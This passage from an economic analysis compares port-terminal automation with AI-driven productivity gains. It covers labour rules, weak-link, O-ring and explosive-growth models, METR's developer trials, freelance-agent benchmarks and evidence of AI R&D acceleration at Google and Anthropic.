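The employers' best reply is that whether a project costs too much depends partly on labour rules, because staffing rules can remove the savings that would justify the cost. The next table uses the earlier example, in which a move costs $150 at the conventional terminal and automation raises the yearly capital charge from $50 million to $75 million. The number of moves is assumed to stay the same.

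| Share of the saving that the owner keeps | Cost per move, 25% saving | Cost per move, 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | $150 | $135 |
| Half | $163 | $155 |
| None | $175 | $175 |

With a 40 percent saving, automation is clearly worthwhile if the owner keeps all of it, but loses money if half goes to workers or is lost to staffing rules. Crane speed is the same in every row. An owner who expects the result in the middle row would decline to automate and could truthfully cite cost as the reason.

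This reply is convincing for the East Coast, where the contract sets minimum staffing. It is less convincing for the West Coast, where employers have had the right to automate since 2008, with no minimum staffing for fully automated equipment. Only two of the 13 terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach automated during the following decade. Income guarantees and uncertain arbitration reduced the expected return, but operators on UCLA's panel also doubted that the technology would improve performance.

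Labour terms can therefore explain part of the shortfall in savings and some of the slow adoption. But they explain very little of the fall in productivity that McKinsey's respondents reported, unless work slowdowns were common at automated terminals, and there is no good evidence that they were.

### Who should gain, and whether automation protects against strikes

Employers argue that ports which don't modernise will lose cargo, and jobs with it. Fortune (2025) reports their view that US ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The Pacific Maritime Association says that roughly half of West Coast cargo could go through other ports. The risk of losing cargo is a good reason to care about cost and speed, but it supports automation only where automation makes ports cheaper and faster.

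Unions argue that dockworkers bear the losses while owners decide when to automate and keep the gains. Their case is strongest when a project cuts wage costs without making ships leave sooner, because customers may then gain nothing. It is weaker when a union insists on keeping workers the terminal doesn't need, since the owner still pays their full wages and their time is wasted. Income guarantees, early retirement or a shorter week can compensate workers while still letting the terminal become more efficient.

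Protection against strikes is another reason to automate, and operators surveyed by Knatz and colleagues said they had gained more of it than they had sought. The direct value of avoiding a short strike is small. A terminal that makes a million moves a year would lose about 8,200 in a three-day strike, or 0.14 percent of its work over a six-year contract. A slowdown that cut output by a fifth for four months would mean about 67,000 fewer moves. The terminal could lose far more if shipping lines took their business elsewhere after a strike or slowdown, as they may.

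Automation only partly protects a terminal from labour disputes, because most automated terminals still need people to run quay cranes, secure containers on ships and repair machines. On the West Coast, the union obtained the repair work in exchange for accepting automation. A smaller workforce may therefore be able to shut down a more expensive terminal, whose owner has to keep paying for the idle equipment.

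Remote control could weaken workers' leverage if an operator moved the control desks to another city or country. DP World's manager at Fremantle accepted in court that this was possible but said the company had no plan to do it. On the US East Coast, if technology allows work to move off the terminal, the union contract requires that the work stay in the port area and be done by members of the same union.

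## Economic models of partly automated work

Even a fully automated terminal leaves some work to people. In most economic models of such partly automated work, the remaining human work limits the gain until very little of it is left. Models of explosive growth use similar equations but produce far larger gains, mainly because they assume that automation happens faster and that displaced workers move to the remaining work.

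### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. His argument applies to any job with a part that stays slow:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes to the improved part, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. Suppose 80 minutes of a 100-minute job become ten times as fast. The job now takes 20 + 8 = 28 minutes, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 minutes fell to zero, the other 20 would remain, so the whole job could never be more than 5 times as fast.

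The same limit applies to hours of labour. In the hypothetical conventional gang of fifteen, eight people drive tractors. Replacing all eight with driverless vehicles can raise moves per worker-hour to at most 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1, times the old level, however good the vehicles are.

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job happen one after another and that improving one part leaves the others unchanged. It therefore suits a ship's stay at the berth better than it suits the chain of crane, vehicles and yard, which all work at the same time and at the pace of the slowest.

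An operator could test the law using the times its systems already log. If a ship spends 32 hours on cargo work and three hours on other things, doubling the speed of cargo work should cut its stay from 35 hours to 19. A stay longer than 19 hours would mean that automation had slowed something else, perhaps through exceptions. A shorter stay would mean that the operator had also reorganised the work done in the other three hours, and that the law had understated the gain.

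### A production function for tasks

Economists usually allow for some substitution between tasks. Their standard tool is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (Σ αᵢXᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output, Xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The weights add to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, a firm uses about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

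With two equally weighted tasks and σ = ½, ρ is −1 and the function becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ X₁ + ½ ÷ X₂)

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. If a machine makes X₁ unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 2, so perfectly automating half the work can at most double output. This is the same formula as Amdahl's law with p = ½. The result depends heavily on σ, as the next table shows for two equally weighted tasks.

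| σ | Output when one task grows tenfold | Output when one task is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |

When σ is low, a tenfold improvement in the machine already yields nearly all of the possible gain.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) between the steps inside a terminal is close to zero, because every container needs a lift, a trip and a place in the yard, and two trips can't replace a lift. An operator could test this by speeding up only its yard cranes. An unchanged ship rate would support a σ near zero. A partial rise would suggest a higher value, although the yard might just have been the bottleneck some of the time.

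The whole economy is more flexible than a terminal. If shipping stays expensive, customers can buy from closer suppliers or spend their money on something else. Using an elasticity of substitution (σ) measured at a port would therefore probably overstate how much bottlenecks limit the gains from AI elsewhere.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this kind of function to GDP, with σ below one. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. The human tasks are "weak links" that limit total output because they are essential but hard to improve.

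The model also produces Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices. Automation therefore raises the share of income that goes to owners of machines by giving machines more tasks, but lowers it by making each automated task cheaper. Aghion and colleagues show that these effects can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily while workers earn about two-thirds of income, even though they do fewer of the tasks each year.

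Terminal accounts could show whether this happens in ports. The model implies that as yard work and transport become cheaper, a growing share of spending should go to the jobs that people still do, such as securing containers and repairing machines. If wages in those jobs didn't rise and the jobs' share of costs fell, that would be evidence against the model. Anyone using the accounts this way would have to separate these effects from those of union bargaining, which raised pay on the US West Coast before most terminals had automated anything.

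Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on weak links. They use σ = 0.3 and calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

In this formula, s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it would raise GDP by just under a fifth. Automating that work would instead raise GDP by 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

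The assumption that "everything else stayed the same" means that the displaced office workers produce nothing. If the other two-thirds of GDP is divided equally between manual work and capital, and the displaced workers double the amount of manual work, output rises by about 48 percent at σ = 0.3, instead of 19 percent.

The best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a modern desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of income in US private business fell from around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3 percent, although firms used vastly more computing power. The share should fall in this way if σ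 is below one.

Their estimates of past automation are less secure. They find that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87 percent of the later growth in productivity. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated by each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

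Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with AI automating both research and production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that nothing in the model stops the acceleration once machines can do every essential task.

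### O-ring production

A task can also hold back the others through poor quality. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In simple form, the value of a product depends on the quality of each step multiplied together:

value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q lies between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). Ten steps at 0.99 give a value of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.5, the value falls to 0.46. Improving one step also adds more value when the others are better. Raising the tenth step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.08 when the other nine are at 0.99, but less than half as much when they are at 0.90.

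*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose there are three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day that the worker spends on it. Without a machine, the worker spends a third of the day on each task, and multiplying the three qualities gives a value of ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 0.037. A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.2 does it worse than the worker did, but the worker can now spend half the day on each of the other two, so the value rises to 0.2 × ½ × ½, or 0.05.

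Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return from automating the next, so firms may do best to automate several at once. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They conclude that forecasts based on counting how many of a job's tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

Comparing terminals that automated different steps would help to test this. The O-ring model would gain support if automating the yard and vehicles together improved results by much more than the sum of the gains from automating each alone. The operators' survey offers slight evidence against that, because operators of fully automated and semi-automated terminals rated their savings per container almost identically. But driverless vehicles also cost more to buy, and scores from 0 to 7 are a poor substitute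 for financial accounts. A better test would compare the same equipment at terminals with good and bad software. If the O-ring model is right, the equipment should be worth much more where the software is good.

Dependence between steps also creates risks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker who uses AI to damage one link can stop the whole chain.

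### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe how adopting a broadly useful technology can distort measured productivity. Such a technology requires investment in things like training and new ways of working, which national accounts measure poorly. While firms are making the investment, statisticians count the workers involved but miss much of what they produce, so productivity looks too low. When the investment pays off, statisticians count the extra output but not the asset behind it, so productivity growth looks too high.

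For example, a terminal with 100 employees normally makes 100,000 moves a year. During its first automated year, ten of them test software and retrain colleagues, and the terminal makes 90,000 moves. Measured productivity falls 10 percent, although the work of those ten also has lasting value. Later the 100 employees make 115,000 moves a year. Measured productivity is then 28 percent above its low point, but part of that gain is a return on the earlier testing and retraining.

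Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that, after adjusting for such investment in computer hardware and software, US productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the effect was strongest for software and that AI's effect was still small but growing.

Maasvlakte II's slow start and later improvement look like a J-curve, but the theory explains only part of the pattern. It applies to the hours that staff spent fixing software and learning the system, which were an investment even though they moved no containers. It does not explain the slow cranes in 2015, which delayed ships regardless of how that investment was accounted for.

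To test the J-curve theory, an operator would have to publish its annual spending on software, testing and training, along with its output. A period of heavy spending followed by years of higher output would support the theory. Two operators told GAO that their automated equipment was unexpectedly still slower after several years, which is evidence against it. If statisticians had counted Auckland's software spending as an investment before the port's write-off, they would have overstated the port's productivity. A forecaster who uses the J-curve to excuse poor early results should say in advance how long those results can last.

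### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. Their central argument is that an economy can reinvest its output to build more machines, but so far it has not been able to produce more workers that way. AI that does everything a worker does would remove this limit.

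One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments relies on ideas as well as labour. If AI can replace workers, doubling all the machines, including the AI, should roughly double output. Some of the extra output can pay for research, which raises productivity and increases output further. This feedback speeds up growth even when new ideas get harder to find. Using existing estimates of how much harder ideas get to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling all the machines raised output by at least about 60 percent.

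Another argument needs no new ideas, only cheap AI workers. In their calculation, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 prices and a guess at how much computation the brain performs. At that price, an economy would have to save and invest 20 percent of its output to grow explosively, which is a normal rate. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They accepted that explosive growth would be unlikely at that price, though they expected hardware to keep getting cheaper.

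Their remaining argument uses the same production function as the weak-link models, but assumes that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. In the example with two equal tasks and σ = ½, everyone works on the second task, so twice as much of it gets done and output rises fourfold instead of doubling. The next table extends this to other cases, treating labour as the only input and AI output as unlimited.

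| Share of tasks that people still do | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes when the last tasks are automated. Even at the low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) that Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 27-fold if workers can move to the remaining tasks.

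Whether growth is explosive depends on how fast this happens. A hundredfold increase is 36 percent a year over 15 years, but 12 percent a year over 40. AI output would also be limited. If AI added only nine times the existing human effort to each task, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, unreliable AI and people's preference for human service, and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50% if AI can do nearly all work, because they are applying their models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

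### The GATE model

The research group Epoch AI turned these ideas into a simulation, *GATE* (2025). In it, investment buys computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks and more of each. The extra output then pays for more computing power. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. Human and digital workers are interchangeable in any task that AI can do, but different tasks still limit one another because they are poor substitutes (σ is about 0.6).

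*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. Growth therefore accelerates well before nearly all work is automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.6, unlimited AI labour in 30 percent of tasks would raise the economy's effective labour about 2.5 times, provided displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If that took five years, effective labour would grow about 20 percent a year.

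Potlogea and Ho then added three constraints on growth: AI developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who can't change tasks. Growth was still 12 percent at 40 percent automation and became explosive around full automation.

One reason to doubt *GATE* is that it already gets some things wrong. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, while the largest announced project has commitments of around $500 billion. It also predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI assumes that AI can replace all human labour without robots or other extra equipment, which is especially unrealistic for a port. On the other hand, *GATE* leaves out any effect of AI on research in other fields, and that effect could make growth faster. In its guide to the model,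 Epoch AI says that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

### What separates the two sides

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' belief in weak links. But Erdil and Besiroglu and the GATE team also include weak links in their models, and Jones and Tonetti's model can also produce explosive growth. These researchers disagree mainly about how strong the links are and how long they last.

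The dispute is partly about what existing estimates of substitution measure. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ from studies of capital and labour, which give values of about 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti reply that such studies overstate σ between tasks, because firms also hand more tasks to machines when wages rise. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. Their argument is a good reason to prefer a lower σ, but it doesn't establish a value of 0.3.

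The models also differ on whether displaced workers move to other tasks. GATE's standard version assumes they do, and port payrolls would support that if they showed that most former drivers went on to repair machines or run cranes. Rotterdam's settlement is some evidence against that assumption, because it paid older dockworkers to work less and then retire.

The models differ most on timing. Jones and Tonetti base their slower scenario on 70 years of US data. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than even Jones's fastest scenario allows. In GATE, AI starts doing a task as soon as there is enough computing power for it. Ports are strong evidence against that assumption for heavy equipment, since fewer than one terminal in ten had automated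 its yard more than thirty years after the first one did. They are weaker evidence about software, which a firm can copy without rebuilding its site.

The planned doubling of capacity at Maasvlakte II will test, on a small scale, the claim that machines can multiply labour. If volume doubles while the workforce hardly grows, the terminal will have overcome its labour limit by buying machines and land. If it needs nearly twice as many people to repair equipment, secure containers and clear exceptions, these weak links will still tie its output to the size of its workforce. Port data can't be used to test the feedback from output to research, because moving containers faster doesn't itself produce better crane designs.

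## Gains measured where AI is already in use

Economic models don't settle how much the remaining human work will limit the gains from AI. Researchers have started to measure those gains directly, by timing people at work, judging finished projects and studying the companies that build AI. In an early trial, experienced software developers expected AI to make them faster, but it slowed them down. McKinsey's respondents reported a similar reversal with port automation. Results from 2026 are considerably better, though gains for whole organisations are much less certain than gains on single tasks.

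### Timing developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 developers of open-source software who had worked on their projects for five years on average and had moderate experience with AI. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a popular code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from the AI company Anthropic.

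METR began a second trial in August 2025. The table gives the results of both.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, forecast beforehand | −24% | |
| First trial, own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| First trial, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

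Taking 19 percent longer means finishing 16 percent fewer tasks an hour, which is slightly worse than the fall in productivity that McKinsey's respondents reported. This is much better evidence than McKinsey's, because the developers recorded their hours and the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random. Even just after doing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Terminal managers who scored the benefits of automation years later in the port surveys could easily have made the same mistake.

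A trial at Google the previous summer had a better result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI features cut the time by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval. The developers in METR's study may have known their own code so well that AI had little to add. Auckland's port was in a similar position before it automated, since its crane rate was already the highest in New Zealand.

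### Why the second trial probably understates the gain

By late 2025 many developers were using agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In the second trial, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Neither group's result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably saved more time than its estimates show.

The main reason is that developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would be randomly barred from using AI on about half their tasks, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

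A few tasks like that can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks, which take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two long ones, which take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial shows a saving of 10 percent instead of 50. But the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either of the long tasks without AI. In that case they weren't worth 20 hours each, and 50 percent is too high.

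Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. Others did unrelated work while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. The refusals are only weak evidence of a large gain, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* breaks down the second trial's results by task and developer. The overall speed-up is about 6 percent, but it ranges from 5 to 25 percent depending on the context. Another estimate, based on assumptions chosen to favour large gains, is 20 percent.

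Gains reported in surveys are far higher. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents to its survey on AI use put their median speedup at 3 times and the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Amdahl's law would give the smaller gain in value if the tripled speed applied to between 43 and 75 percent of their working time. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

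These answers are probably too high. The figure of 1.3 is for a month during METR's trial, which timed experienced developers and found a slowdown, though the survey covered different people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about that trial. The rising trend is more believable than the levels, since people who exaggerate by the same proportion each year would still get the direction right.

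### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do a whole job, rather than timing a person who uses AI. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. Work that falls short counts as a failure, even if a person could fix it in an hour.

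In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model succeeded on 41.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and its competitor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent, according to the same announcement.

A success rate doesn't directly show how much money a client would save. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if the agent fails. The freelancer charges $600, the agent's attempt costs $20, and checking the result takes $50 worth of the client's time.

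| Agent's success rate | Average cost per project | Change from hiring the freelancer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $655 | +9% |
| 21% | $544 | −9% |
| 41.3% | $422 | −30% |

In this example, the agent loses money until it succeeds on about 12 percent of projects. Agents could therefore improve for quite a while before clients gained anything. A client who tried one in 2025 and gave up would have been right at the time, but a year later would have been better off using one. If checking the work cost $250 instead of $50, even the newest agent would not pay for itself.

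The freelance projects in the index also differ from port work in that each is separate. When an agent fails at one, the client loses some time and the price of one attempt, but other projects carry on, whereas one stopped crane can hold up a ship. Partly reliable machines are therefore better suited to separate projects than to a terminal, as long as someone can easily recognise a bad result.

### Inside the companies that build AI

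AI companies use their own products more heavily than almost anyone, so they should be among the first organisations to see large gains. By October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. According to the report, AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

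Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

AI can write most of the code without speeding up engineers' work very much. Suppose engineers spend 30 percent of their time on code. AI makes 12 percent of the changes with no human time, and the rest take people a quarter of the time they used to. Coding is then 4.5 times as fast, but the engineers' whole job is only 1.3 times as fast. If experiments also have to wait for computing power, the laboratory gains even less, just as a terminal gains less from faster quay cranes when its vehicles can't keep up.

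The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more positive in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not go as far as claiming that the process runs without people.

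The two accounts could both be accurate. Google published its report with Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models it released between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after all four were out. AI could also have helped engineers debug and release models sooner without making each one a bigger advance. Either source could be biased, because Google treats faster AI research as a risk in its report, and an executive has reason to make the company's progress sound impressive. The report is better evidence for the period it covers because Google compared its progress with an earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu's interview gives some reason to think the effect has grown since, but he gave no figure for it.

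Anthropic appears to have gained more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

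If that is right, Anthropic is the best example so far of an organisation whose output, not just its coding, has sped up because of AI. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz, who accepts the estimate and finds it alarming, concedes that the models Anthropic has released could also fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models that only the company can use.

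The amount of code a company produces wouldn't show how much AI has sped up its work overall. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of code only up to a limit. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double it. By this argument, a company that produces several times as much code has either found ways around the bottleneck or started writing a lot of less valuable code. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the argument's assumptions.

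Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor's changes amounted to more than 24 hours of unaided work. Contributors may have submitted a week's work at once on some of those days, but that would explain the growth only if they also began submitting larger batches.

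### The work that agents still do badly

OpenAI's figures show that AI agents perform unevenly across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finished 46 percent of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks by themselves but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Some researchers ran up $23,000 a day in computing costs by using agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to almost $6 million per researcher, far more than the researcher's own time is likely to cost.

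Agents do worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. This was a single comparison with a successful paper, which most human researchers would probably also fail to match.

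METR found a similar weakness when it updated its measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, defined by how long the tasks take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, and progress is still exponential for some capabilities. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

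The usual explanation is that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. There is no such check for choosing a research direction, which is the part of the work that most resembles operating a quay crane at an automated terminal.

### Exceptions in AI's work

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how often models fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, which typically took about a minute. They also chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

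The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, the average fell to 86 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent, and the worst scored 19 percent.

If mistakes were spread at random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

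A model that fails one question usually answers close variants correctly, so its result on one version is a poor guide to its result on another. An office therefore can't rely on tests to find the cases it should give to a person, as it could if the mistakes were consistent. Asking another model to check doesn't always help, either. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

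The time lost to such exceptions depends heavily on whether someone has to look for them. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to process a form, and AI does it instantly but gets 3 percent of forms wrong. Each mistake takes 20 minutes to fix. If mistakes are obvious, the average form now takes 0.6 minutes of the clerk's time. If the clerk has to spend four minutes reading every form to find them, the average is 4.6 minutes, so the gain falls from almost seventeenfold to about twofold. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent would save only 0.4 minutes more per form, unless the clerk felt safe enough to stop checking.

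The human testers got 91 percent of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the leading models' scores on the full set. People did worst on logic and mathematics, while models did worst on images, so the results show that a firm without AI would make different errors, but not necessarily fewer.

About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with mathematics. For Gemini 4 Carbon, extra reasoning raised the share of groups with 16 correct answers by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol-handling but by only 3 in vision. This is a concern for terminals, because damaged containers and unreadable numbers are also visual problems. However, terminals generally use cameras and software built for these tasks, so their error rates could be quite different.

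### Jobs and the national economy

The newest studies of employers and their workforces mostly measure jobs rather than output. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports no discernible fall in total headcount.

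This resembles what happened at Los Angeles and Long Beach, where people waiting to join the union had more to lose than its members. The evidence on AI is less clear. Machines at the ports visibly took over the driving, whereas in Canada hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Even where AI is the cause, a fall in hiring doesn't establish a productivity gain, because employers may be acting on gains they expect but haven't yet had.

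The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. The construction boom is among the largest in peacetime, but most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP.

Neither figure measures what people gain by using AI. Auckland's spending on its automated yard also added to New Zealand's GDP during construction, but the yard never worked properly. Furman calls the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large". The J-curve is one reason gains might not show up yet.

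If people used AI for a tenth of all work and did that work in 18 percent less time, as METR's returning developers did, the country could produce the same output with 1.8 percent fewer hours. If that gain were spread over three years, it would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Furman's conclusion is therefore compatible with real gains on the tasks where people use AI. It is harder to reconcile with the survey in which people said they were working three times as fast, unless such people are a small part of the workforce.

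### How quickly poor results have improved

AI differs most from the ports in how quickly it recovered. METR's second trial began two months after the first ended, and the returning developers had already gone from a slowdown to a probable gain. Maasvlakte II took more than four years to begin improving steadily. A developer can switch to a better model without rebuilding anything, whereas a terminal keeps its cranes and layout for decades.

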